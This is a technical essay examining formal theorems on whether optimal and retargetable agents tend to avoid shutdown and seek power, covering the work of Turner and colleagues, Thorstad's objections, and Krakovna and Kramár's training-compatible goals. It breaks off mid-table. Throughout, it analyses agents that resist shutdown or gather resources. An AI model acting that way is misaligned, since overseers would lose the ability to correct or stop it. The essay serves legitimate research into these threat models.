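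Irregular randomness is another obstacle, because it makes exact copies hard to find. Suppose an attempt to prevent shutdown works only with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent in Off. The attempt leads to RSDs with weight 1 − q on Off and the remaining q on one or more other states, while accepting shutdown puts weight 1 on Off. Swapping states moves these weights around without changing their sizes, so it can't turn one distribution into the other, and Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply.

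The conclusion still holds in this simple case. If the other state has reward b and Off has reward a, trying to prevent shutdown gives an average of (1 − q)a + qb, which is higher than a whenever b is. An average-optimal agent should therefore make the attempt for the same reward functions as if it were certain to succeed, however small q is. This direct comparison may not be possible in a more complicated environment, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later research to deal with sets of RSDs that are only almost similar.

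### The conjecture about resources

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the shutdown result to conjecture that very farsighted optimal agents will usually gather resources to gain power, leaving any other agents around them worse off. They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points to the same gap, arguing that even if agents tend to preserve their options by avoiding shutdown, someone still has to explain how this leads to the disempowerment of humans.

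The theorems give little basis for concluding that seeking POWER harms other people. An MDP has one agent, and any other people appear only as part of the transition function. The theorems also don't separately represent resources, such as energy or money, that one agent could take from another. In the two-room example, going right tends to be optimal and POWER-seeking even though it takes nothing from anyone. Whether seeking POWER harms others depends on whether the long-run behaviours it makes available to the agent are possible only at their expense.

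## How the results depend on the distribution over reward functions

The theorems hold for "most" reward distributions. How much this helps an observer predict an agent's behaviour depends on what the observer already believes about the agent's goal.

At one extreme, the observer knows the agent's goal. For example, the agent in the two-room example might get a reward of 1 in Off and 0 in every other state. Off and Start, which is one step away from Off, then have POWER 1, and the other six states have POWER 0. This doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because this reward function is only one of the eight in its orbit.

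At the other extreme, an IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, so any claim about most members of the orbit must hold for it. The same is true of any distribution that permutations of the states leave unchanged, a property statisticians call exchangeability. For example, placing a single reward of 1 on one of the eight states at random gives an exchangeable distribution, although the rewards aren't independent.

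Most realistic beliefs lie between these extremes. Suppose an observer thinks that, with probability p, the designers managed to give the agent the reward function that rewards only Off. Otherwise the observer has no idea what the goal is and treats the rewards as IID and uniform on [0, 1]. For a farsighted agent at Start, the earlier figures for uniform rewards give these thresholds:

| Claim | Holds while p is below |
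|---|---|
| R1 has more POWER than Off | 1/7, about 14% |
| Going right is more likely to be optimal than going to Off | 113/593, about 19% |
| Avoiding Off is more likely to be optimal than going there | 127/367, about 35% |

If p is 40%, all three claims are false for this observer. The orbit of the observer's distribution has eight members, one for each state that might be the only one with a reward. As we would expect from the theorem about average reward, going right is more likely to be optimal than going to Off in seven of them, but not in the eighth, which represents the observer's actual beliefs.

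### From identical distributions to orbits

The first versions of the paper avoided this problem by assuming IID reward throughout. A later revision by Turner and colleagues extended the results from deterministic environments to random transitions, but it still assumed that every state's reward came from the same continuous distribution on [0, 1]. Its abstract called such distributions "neutral".

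The IID assumption made stronger results possible. No state could have less POWER than the mean reward, and a state had exactly that much only if the agent had a single visit distribution available from it. Off therefore had the lowest possible POWER. There was also an exact formula for the cost of waiting. If the agent has to take ℓ forced steps from s₀ before it reaches a state s, then

POWER(s₀, γ) = (1 − γ^ℓ) · (mean reward) + γ^ℓ · POWER(s, γ)

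For uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, three forced steps before R1 reduce POWER from 0.667 to about 0.62. Under other distributions, forced steps through highly rewarded states can increase POWER, and Off can have the most POWER, as above.

Even under IID reward, the layout of the environment doesn't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues proved in the same revision that this can also depend on the shape of the distribution from which each state draws its reward. A smaller example than theirs shows why. In it, an agent can either go to C and stay there, or spend one step in A and then stay in B. If the states have rewards a, b and c, the first choice has a normalised value of c and the second has a normalised value of (1 − γ)a + γb.

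If rewards are uniform, each choice is better half of the time, whatever the discount rate. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², going to C is better with probability 1/2 + γ(1 − γ)/9, or about 0.53 at γ = ½. If low rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is √x, going through A is better with probability 0.54 at γ = ½. These results differ because an average of two rewards tends to lie closer to the mean than a single reward does. The single reward is therefore larger more often when most rewards are above the mean, and the average is larger more often when most are below it.

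Neither choice contains a copy of the other, so the published theorems can't be used to compare them. In the cases the theorems do cover, the result is the same for every IID distribution.

IID reward is also a poor description of most goals people might have in mind. If a robot's goal is to keep a vase intact, thousands of states share the same reward because the vase is intact in all of them. Under IID reward, knowing the reward of one such state would reveal nothing about the others. The published version covers goals with this kind of structure, but its claims are about a goal together with all its permutations, and most permutations destroy the structure. After a random permutation, the robot's goal is to be in some arbitrary collection of states, with the vase intact in some and broken in others. (Tarsney takes another approach for decision trees, stating conditions on randomly drawn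 utilities.)

### Equal weight for every permutation

The definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is the counting measure and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Equal weights suit an observer who knows which reward values occur but has no information about which states have them.

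Turner and colleagues say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where their conditions hold. They add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still worry that it may be hard to find reward functions in the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about engineering that they don't prove.

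The proof shows how unequal the weights can be while the result still holds. It pairs each member D that opposes the claim with a different member φD that supports it. If no opposing member has more weight than its partner, the supporting members have at least half of the weight of all members that aren't ties. If an opposing member can have up to k times the weight of its partner, the proof guarantees the supporting members only a share of 1/(1 + k), which is a quarter when k = 3.

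The guarantee for shutdown is stronger when there are many alternatives. If the agent can stay in any of 999 other states, the few members of the orbit that favour Off must have, on average, more than 999 times the weight of the others for Off to be likely to be the only average-optimal choice.

Designers can easily meet this condition when they can set the reward of each state directly, for example by giving Off a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. If they can influence the goal only indirectly, meeting the condition may be hard, but the number of permutations doesn't measure how hard.

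### Simple reward functions

Weights can also be unequal for reasons unrelated to the designers' intentions. A common proposal in the theory of inductive inference is to favour hypotheses with short descriptions. Applied to goals, it assigns a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ to a reward function that takes n bits to describe, which is very different from the counting measure. The function "1 in the right room, 0 elsewhere" has a short description, but in a large environment nearly all of its permutations would require a long list of states.

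The pairing argument still holds in a weaker form. To describe φr, one can describe r and add an instruction to swap certain states. If the instruction takes K bits, φr has at least 2⁻ᴷ times the weight of r. Reward functions that satisfy the claim are then guaranteed at least 1/(1 + 2ᴷ) of the weight, which is 1/9 for three bits and less than one in a thousand for ten.

This is a worst case, in which every opposing reward function is much simpler than its partner. There is no obvious reason to expect this when the swap exchanges two similar rooms. But if the swap exchanges shutdown with an ordinary state, one may be much easier to describe than the other.

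Another symmetry is between a reward function r and its negative, −r, which are about equally simple. If staying in Off is the only average-optimal choice under r, then under −r it is worse than every alternative. So if a prior gives r and −r equal weight, the probability that Off is the only average-optimal choice can't exceed one half. This argument doesn't need permutations, but it assumes that designers are no more likely to reward shutdown than to penalise it.

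For a concrete case, take the eight reward functions that give 1 either to every state in one part of the two-room example or to every state outside that part:

| States with reward 1 | Optimal first moves from Start |
|---|---|
| Left room | Left |
| Everything outside the left room | Right or Off |
| Right room | Right |
| Everything outside the right room | Left or Off |
| Off | Off |
| Everything except Off | Left or right |
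| Start | Any |
| Everything except Start | Any |

If all eight reward functions are equally likely, left and right are equally likely to be optimal. The right room's extra option adds no value, because every function gives R1 and R2 the same reward. Although L1, R1 and Off have the same POWER, 1/2, avoiding Off is strictly better under three of the functions and strictly worse under only one, because the agent can avoid Off by going to either of two rooms.

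So a preference for simple goals can remove an advantage that depends on fine distinctions between states while leaving one that depends on coarser distinctions. The result also depends on the language used to measure simplicity. If the agent's sensors registered the difference between R1 and R2 more directly than the difference between the rooms, different reward functions would count as simple.

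### Rewards for states and utilities over histories

The theorems use permutations of states because the reward function is defined on states. If a goal is defined on something else, the permutations and the count change.

Take an agent with a screen and two buttons, which presses a button three times. One button disconnects the screen if the agent presses it first, and the screen then stays dark. If the first press is the other button, the screen stays connected, and each of the next two presses produces a cross or a circle, depending on the button. Suppose the agent's utility is an independent draw from one continuous distribution for each possible history. The chance that disconnecting the screen is optimal then depends on what counts as a history:

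| Utility depends on | Possibilities if connected | Possibilities if disconnected | Chance that disconnecting is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All the pictures | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| All the pictures and button presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

When the utility depends only on the pictures, a longer future strengthens the tendency to stay connected. With ten presses after the first instead of two, the chance that disconnecting is optimal falls from 1/5 to 1/1,025. A similar tendency appears when the agent would lose only part of its control. If four buttons would produce four different pictures, and the wrong first press leaves only two of those pictures available, then two further presses allow 16 sequences with full control and 4 without it. Keeping full control is then optimal with probability 4/5.

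When the utility also depends on the button presses, the tendency disappears, however long the future is. The agent can still press either button after disconnecting the screen, and each sequence of presses counts as a different history with its own utility. Each history that can follow one first move has a counterpart that can follow the other, so neither move has an advantage.

One can do the same to any MDP by adding a record of past actions to the state. The environment becomes a tree in which every state has as many branches as there are actions. From any state, the tree ahead looks the same, so under IID reward every state has the same POWER. Off is then no longer one state, because each sequence of ineffective actions leads to a new one. (The tree is infinite, while the theorems assume a finite number of states, but the symmetry is plain without them.)

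Letting the reward depend on the current action, but not on earlier ones, has a milder effect. Suppose the agent has three actions, all of which keep it in Off, while only two keep it in R1 or R2. When reward depends only on the state, a very farsighted agent has POWER 1/2 in Off and 2/3 in R1. With a uniform IID reward for each state-action pair, the values are 3/4 and slightly more than 4/5, so the gap narrows but doesn't close.

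How serious this problem is depends on whether utility functions over complete histories are a sensible model of goals. For any behaviour, including pressing dead buttons in a particular order, some such function makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. A randomly drawn function will almost always depend on such details, whereas an agent that wants coffee would be indifferent between two histories that differ only in which dead buttons it pressed.

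State-based rewards exclude many of these goals, so the tendency to keep options open depends partly on the assumption that goals concern the results of actions. This assumption is plausible for most goals people would give a machine, but it isn't a mathematical fact. It also doesn't specify what counts as a result. A model of a customer-service chatbot could include the messages it sends after the customer has closed the window, and then the chatbot would lose no options when the customer leaves. Turner's answer in *MDPs are not subjective* applies here too. For an existing system, one can inspect how it encodes its observations and actions.

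### A large network in place of shutdown

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad bases an objection on the dependence on states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of those in both rooms, so for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left or right.

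It doesn't have to be very large. If the agent can also stay put in each Dreamland state, three states are enough to match R0, R1 and R2. For uniform IID rewards and a very farsighted agent, the calculation used earlier for Off gives these probabilities:

| Number of states in Dreamland | Entering Dreamland | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Off) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
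| 10 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat they identify isn't durable, since we could remove it by telling agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it undermines their argument, because they would have to give up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

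The first option is easier to accept than it seems. The theorems do imply that agents with random goals would tend to enter Dreamland, and Turner accepted the same conclusion for a game with an enormous number of distinct "game over" states. But this gives us an easy way to make agents safe only if their goals assign a separate random reward to each state in Dreamland. If all those states share a single draw, the probability of entering is 0.24 again, however many states there are.

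Enlarging Dreamland also doesn't change a goal the agent already has. An agent that wants to make coffee can't get any in Dreamland, whether Dreamland has three states or three million. In the earliest version of their paper, Turner and colleagues used coffee and a vaccine for a deadly virus as examples of tasks people care about, and observed that a deactivated agent can't collect reward for them. Dreamland would attract many agents with random goals but few with goals of this kind.

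This reply already relies on the second option, and Thorstad is right that doing so changes the argument. Someone now has to judge which differences between states matter to the agent's goal before counting outcomes. They can still count afterwards, with Dreamland as a single outcome, but the same grouping has to apply outside Dreamland. For example, if the goal depends only on which room the agent is in, the right room loses its advantage over the left.

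The tendency to avoid shutdown then depends on whether plausible goals distinguish more outcomes outside Dreamland than inside it. There is good reason to think they do, because most goals people would give an agent concern the outside world, and nothing there depends on which sheep the agent is counting. But this argument relies on the content of the goals rather than the structure of the state graph.

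### Permuted values and the agent's own values

The other objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". In Thorstad's example, set in the two-room environment, the reward is 3 for Off, 2 each for L1 and L2, 1 each for R1 and R2, and 0 for the rest, so the agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the rewards of Off and L1 would make it go left, and swapping those of Off and one of the final states on the right would make it go right. But the agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with other values doesn't affect its choice.

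Thorstad puts the objection in terms of involutions, whereas "most" is defined over the whole orbit. This doesn't weaken his point. The orbit of his example has 1,680 members. Avoiding Off is strictly better by average reward for 1,210 of them (72%), Off is strictly better for 321 (19%), and the remaining 149 are ties.

The most natural reply is that the count, like optimality probability, is meant for predicting what an agent with an unknown goal will do, not for describing what motivates it. An observer who knows that the agent's reward function is in this orbit, but not which one it is, should assign a 72% probability to the agent strictly preferring to avoid Off.

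Thorstad anticipates something close to this. He suggests that the worry is best understood as one about nearby possible agents. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down seems lucky to want that, since slightly different training could easily have given it permuted values. He denies that permuted values are nearby in this sense. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. If blackmail and murder are added to the possible actions, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but that person is hardly more likely to commit one.

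This is a strong argument against equal weights, and his own example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the designers aim for his reward function but may swap the rewards of two states. Of the 28 possible swaps, 7 involve Off and make the agent avoid shutdown, while the other 21 leave shutdown as the best choice. If all swaps are equally likely, a swap makes the agent avoid shutdown in 25% of cases, compared with 72% for the whole orbit. Both figures concern departures from the same intended goal, and we would need to know how designers go wrong to tell which is closer to the truth.

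Thorstad cites the moral understanding of language models to support the idea that advanced systems would learn acceptable values. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a system can tell which methods people would reject. It is weaker evidence of how the system would act when pursuing a goal, since the test was only a conversation about an imaginary case.

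The objection most weakens the inference from "most permutations" to "most agents we will build". Turner and colleagues disclaimed a form of that inference in the paper's first version, writing that their concern was not that people would build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. They concluded that we should have a specific reason to believe that a very farsighted optimal agent's reward function won't lead to an undesirable outcome.

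Thorstad offers one such reason, which is that the agent would be reasonably good at learning values and would have reasonable training data. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how agents acquire their goals, including which goals fit the rewards they received in training, and a rewardless MDP contains no information about that.

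## Decision rules that are not optimal: retargetability

The theorems so far concern agents that find the best policy for their reward function, which real agents rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough. An agent is retargetable if rearranging the numbers its choice depends on can redirect that choice from one outcome to another. Optimal agents are retargetable because they follow the highest reward wherever it is placed, but so are many agents that choose badly.

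### Retargetable rules

Suppose a decision rule depends on parameters θ, such as the utilities of the possible outcomes. For a set of outcomes X, let p(X | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in X. The parameters favour set A over set B if p(A | θ) is larger than p(B | θ). As with reward functions, the orbit of θ is the set of all permutations of θ.

A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation φ works for every θ in the following sense:

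if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

For example, suppose an agent can take a pen from a table or one item from a box that holds a coin, a cup and a book. It always takes the item with the highest utility. Whenever the pen is best, swapping the utilities of the pen and the coin makes the coin best, so the rule is retargetable from the pen to the box.

So at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A. The permutation φ turns each member that favours A into one that favours B, and it never turns two members into the same one. The proof about POWER required φ to be its own inverse, but this argument doesn't, because the definition assumes the change of preference that the earlier proof had to derive from a fact about options.

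### A majority of n to 1

The pen has three rivals, so one would expect more than a bare majority for the box. To get it, Turner and Tadepalli use several permutations at once. They first fix a set Θ of parameters that count as plausible. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every plausible member θ that favours A:

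1. Each of φ₁θ, …, φₙθ favours B.
2. Each of them is also in Θ.
3. Different permutations never produce the same result, even when they start from different members that favour A.

Their main theorem is that in every orbit, at least n times as many plausible members then favour B as favour A. To prove it, suppose m members of an orbit favour A. The first permutation turns them into m different members that favour B, the second turns them into another m, and so on. The third condition ensures that these groups don't overlap, so at least nm members favour B.

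With utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, the orbit in the example has 24 members. The pen is best in six of them. Swapping the pen's utility with the coin's turns these into six members in which the coin is best, and swapping it with the cup's or the book's gives six more each. The best item is therefore in the box in 18 members and is the pen in the other six, which is exactly the 3 to 1 ratio that the theorem guarantees.

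Without the third condition, several successful swaps don't necessarily give a larger majority. Suppose there are three items, one on the table and two in the box, and the parameters are the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A rule takes the item on the table if an odd number of swaps would put the numbers in ascending order, and otherwise takes something from the box. Any single swap then changes whether the rule chooses the table or the box, so each of the three orders for which it chooses the table has two swaps that redirect it to the box. But these six swaps produce only three different orders, so the count is 3 to 3 instead of 6 to 3. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate a function of this kind to make the same point.

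The second condition deals with parameters that nobody would choose. If the designers would always value the pen above the coin, only 12 of the 24 permutations remain plausible. The pen is best in six of these and the cup or the book in the other six, so the box no longer has a majority. An observer can use knowledge about the designers this way, but only to rule parameters in or out; all the plausible members of an orbit still count equally.

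The theorem gives only whole-number ratios. With two items on the table and three in the box, it guarantees only 1 to 1, even though the best item is in the box in three fifths of the orbit, a ratio of 3 to 2, when all five items have different utilities. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a general version with fractional ratios but do not prove it.

For average-reward optimal policies, they use the same method to answer whether more copies of an option mean a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. In the two-room example, this slightly tightens the earlier bound of one quarter for shutdown, since avoiding Off must be optimal at least three times as often as choosing Off, even when ties are excluded.

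### Which rules qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 result for seven rules, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. Two of them pick an option with the highest expected utility, and differ only in how they treat ties. The others are:

- picking an option with the lowest expected utility;
- Boltzmann choice, a model of noisy decisions in which the probability of an option is proportional to e^(utility/T), where a higher "temperature" T means more noise;
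- drawing k options at random and keeping the best;
- satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea of accepting anything good enough, here a random choice among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold;
- quantilizing, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising, here a random choice from the top fraction q of the options.

The table shows the effect of these rules on the pen and the box. The first column of numbers gives the chance that the agent takes the pen when the pen ranks first, second, third or last.

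| Rule | Chance of taking the pen, by its rank | Favour pen | Favour box | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best item | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Take the worst item | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.44, 0.31, 0.19, 0.06 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 2 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Quantilizing, top half | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
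| Take any item at random | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Always take the pen | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule fails the definition. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn" because it chooses from the smaller set whatever its parameters are, so no permutation can redirect it. The random rule also ignores its parameters, but it meets the definition trivially because it never favours the pen.

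A satisficer with a threshold of 2 never favours the pen, but in half of the orbit it is tied between the pen and the box. The paper's own example compares four rules for utilities 10, 5 and 0 and a box of two items. According to its caption, two thirds of the permutations strictly favour the box under each rule. But the figures beside the caption show that, for the satisficer, only two of the six permutations do so and the other four are ties. The theorem is still correct, because it compares only the orbit members for which the rule strictly favours one option.

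These rules qualify for a common reason. Each depends only on the expected utilities of the options and not on their names, so if the pen and the coin exchange utilities, they also exchange their chances. Write u for the old utilities and φu for the new ones, and suppose the agent used to favour the pen over the box. Then

p(box | φu) ≥ p(coin | φu) = p(pen | u) > p(box | u) ≥ p(coin | u) = p(pen | φu)

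and the agent now favours the box. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general theorem along these lines for every rule that chooses on the basis of expected utilities alone. It covers some very odd agents, such as one that picks whichever option has an expected utility closest to 7 and breaks ties at random. This removes one natural hope about the original theorems, that agents would lose the tendency if they merely optimised less hard.

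This theorem does not cover rules that treat some options differently from others regardless of their utility. For example, the proof for the quantilizer assumes that it starts from a uniform distribution over options. Suppose instead that it starts from a distribution that gives the pen 70% and each item in the box 10%, and then picks from the top half of that distribution by utility. It then chooses the pen with probability 1, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 when the pen ranks first, second, third or fourth, so the pen is now more likely to be chosen than the box in 18 of the 24 permutations. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to starting distributions in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. This distribution breaks that condition, as would one that concentrates on familiar and modest plans.

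### More options are not always enough

The requirement about copies also remains. Suppose an agent can either have outcome x for certain or choose between two gambles on y and z, one with a 30% chance of y and the other with a 70% chance. The gambles outnumber the sure thing, but no permutation of the outcomes turns the sure thing into a gamble. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the sure thing is better whenever x has utility 10 or 9, because y or z then has utility 0 and the better gamble is worth at most 7. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore favours the smaller set, which contains only the sure thing, in four of the six permutations.

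For rules that choose with intermediate probabilities, the tendencies can even run in a circle. Suppose the parameter is 1, 2 or 3, and the rule picks among X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Parameter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y for two of the three parameters, Y is more likely than Z for two, and Z is more likely than X for two. These comparisons form a cycle, so one can't chain such results to find out which outcome the rule tends to produce overall.

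### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives points. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room, but they do not train any agents of their own.

| What they compare | Decision procedure | Result | Support |
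|---|---|---|---|
| Going down as the first action, against the other four actions | Take the action with the highest reward, known in advance or learned by trial | 4 to 1 for the other four | Proof |
| Final screens that require leaving the first room, against all others | Maximise the reward of the screen at step 1,000 | n to 1 for leaving | Proof, given a rough count of screens |
| Items the agent holds at the end | Maximise the total value of the items | 3 to 1 for leaving | Proof, for positive values |
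| Items the agent holds at the end | DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm | Not retargetable | Inference from published scores |
| Items the agent holds at the end | Algorithms that explore more rooms | Retargetable | Informal argument |

In the first case, the learner has 100 trials. It usually repeats the action that has worked best so far, but on a fraction ε of the trials it tries something else. If it tries the best action even once, it learns to choose it. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% when ε is 0.2. The learner then behaves almost exactly like an agent that knows the rewards, and is 4-retargetable for the same reason. The proof doesn't specify ε, but it requires a reasonable amount of exploration. When ε is 0.01, the bound is 78%, which is too weak to show that the learner follows the reward.

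In the second case, any screen can have any reward. Far more screens are possible after leaving the room than without leaving it, since the score, the inventory and the surroundings can all vary more. The number n is the ratio of the two counts, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate n, but say the first count is vastly larger. They also consider an agent that leaves, comes back and ends on a screen it could have reached without leaving. Its departure can't be identified from its last screen, so counting screens can only understate how often agents leave.

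Rewarding each screen separately would look like random noise to a person, so the third case uses a simpler kind of reward. It assigns values to a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet, and the agent collects the total for the items it holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other things. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives the 3 to 1 ratio. This result is the most convincing because the orbit has at most 24 members instead of an astronomical number, and its members are rewards that someone might actually specify.

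The last two rows concern real learning algorithms. In published experiments, the basic version of DQN scored zero in this game, so it never picked up the first key. Changing the value of an item the agent never finds can't change what the agent learns, so no permutation of the four values gets DQN out of the first room.

An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could also learn to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if such an agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make it leave. But by their own account the agent could also finish with both items, which is better than the key alone if both have positive value. An agent that found the best outcome would then leave under either assignment, so the swap is hardly needed. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the case in which every item is worth zero. Permuting four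 zeros changes nothing, so that case is a whole orbit, and an agent that never gets any reward will tend to stay where it is.

They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be more retargetable than DQN. They speculate more generally that learning algorithms impress us largely because we can direct them to many different results, so better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. An agent rewarded only for being in the starting position will learn to stay put. If we move that reward to the end of the game, only a very capable algorithm will learn to get there. They suggest that present systems are similarly safe to train because those systems can't learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown, not because resisting wouldn't serve their goals.

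This plausibly explains why retargetability and usefulness go together. But an algorithm can be useful for a thousand tasks without being retargetable in the theorem's sense, which concerns permutations that replace an outcome in the smaller set with one in the larger. If more resources or a longer life wouldn't make any of those tasks easier, we can infer little about power from the algorithm's ability to switch among them.

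### Where power comes in

The sets A and B in the theorem can be any sets of outcomes, and the theorem doesn't mention states or their value. Turner and Tadepalli connect it to power separately. They say that a trained policy seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value, and that such states usually give access to larger sets of outcomes. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can reach the larger set of endings only by surviving the next move, so they call going for that set power-seeking.

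The same theorem can therefore imply that agents tend to die. Suppose that only one of the agent's five possible first actions in Montezuma's Revenge, going down, doesn't kill it. A rule that chooses among the five actions by a separate reward for each will favour the four fatal ones by 4 to 1. To conclude that agents tend to survive, we have to assume they choose among later consequences, such as the rooms they can end up in. Turner and Tadepalli make this point, and regard retargetability over actions alone as less worrying and less useful.

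Leaving the first room isn't clearly a gain in power either. The agent can stand still at the start of the game, and in the limit as γ approaches 1, staying in place is always at least as POWER-seeking as any other action. The result about final screens shows that agents tend to end up among the more numerous outcomes, so it is closer to a result about optimality probability than to one about POWER.

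An agent that is not optimal may also be unable to use the power it gains. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks an ending at random usually picks one that requires staying alive, so it counts as tending to seek power. But it ignores its goal, so on average over IID rewards it does equally well from every state, and all of its states have equal POWER in the version for bounded agents. The utility minimiser also survives in most cases, but only because some worse outcome is usually available later. Average optimal value measures what an optimal agent could achieve from the states these agents move to, rather than what they would achieve themselves.

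## Whether the results carry over to trained agents

The theorems count permutations of a reward function, or of some other parameter, and give each one equal weight. A developer, however, trains an agent on one particular reward function, and the agent's goals come from that training. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which goals training tends to produce.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind keep the counting argument but restrict it to goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

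### Training-compatible goals

Krakovna and Kramár divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function is training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best one under that function. They assume that training gives the agent a goal that a reward function can represent, and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible set, so it may differ from the reward function the developer used.

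In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct.

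### The choice to shut down

The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, N, where one action always leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. The agent visited neither N nor the shutdown state in training, it can't get from N to any state it did visit, and no reward is negative.

Unlike an agent in Off in the two-room example, this agent collects the reward for shutdown only once and then nothing more.

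For each state that the agent can reach from N and keep returning to forever, let V be the discounted number of visits, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. If the agent arrives after ℓ steps and stays, V = γ^(ℓ−1)/(1 − γ). Let n be the number of these states with V greater than 1. Krakovna and Kramár prove that, in every orbit within the training-compatible set, at least n times as many goals make the agent avoid shutdown as make it shut down. Ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit therefore make the agent avoid shutdown.

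The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward of one of the n states. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under the original goal. One visit to the shutdown state is then worth at least as much as V visits to the other state, so shutdown must have the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward V times by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so it stays on. Each of the n swaps moves the high reward to a different state, which makes the agent's choice n-retargetable in the sense of the previous section. (The inequality is not strict if both rewards are zero, so a goal that gives no reward to anything beyond N produces a tie at best.)

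A state where the agent can stay counts toward n if it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. As the agent becomes more farsighted, more of the states it can reach count toward n, so the bound rises. With nine such states, the guaranteed share is 90%.

The true share of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown is often higher because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the only alternative is a state one step away where the agent can stay. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.9, shutting down is better only if its reward is more than ten times the alternative's, which happens 5% of the time. If the agent collected the shutdown reward forever, the figure would be 50%. In this example, most of the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the assumption that the shutdown reward is collected only once, not from the number of alternatives.

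For the same reason, the assumption that no reward is negative matters a lot. Suppose the agent can shut down or settle in one of two other states, and the rewards are −1, −2 and −3 in some order. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at least −3 for shutting down and at most −10 for settling in another state, so shutting down is best in all six orderings. In the models of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, subtracting the same amount from every reward never changes which policy is best.

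### A gap in the proof

Krakovna and Kramár claim that a training-compatible goal always remains so when the rewards of unvisited states are permuted, since those rewards don't affect what the agent received in training. This doesn't follow from their definition if "best" refers to discounted future reward, as their discussion of optimal behaviour suggests. The definition compares the agent's action with every other available action, including those that would have led to unvisited states, so the rewards of those states can affect which action is best.

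A small counterexample shows the problem. During training, an agent stays in a state T and never tries the door to N. From N it could go to C and stay there, or shut down. Let γ be 0.9, and let the rewards of T, N, C and shutdown be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 in some order. Only five of the twelve possible arrangements make staying in T optimal:

| T | N | C | Shutdown | Best choice at N |
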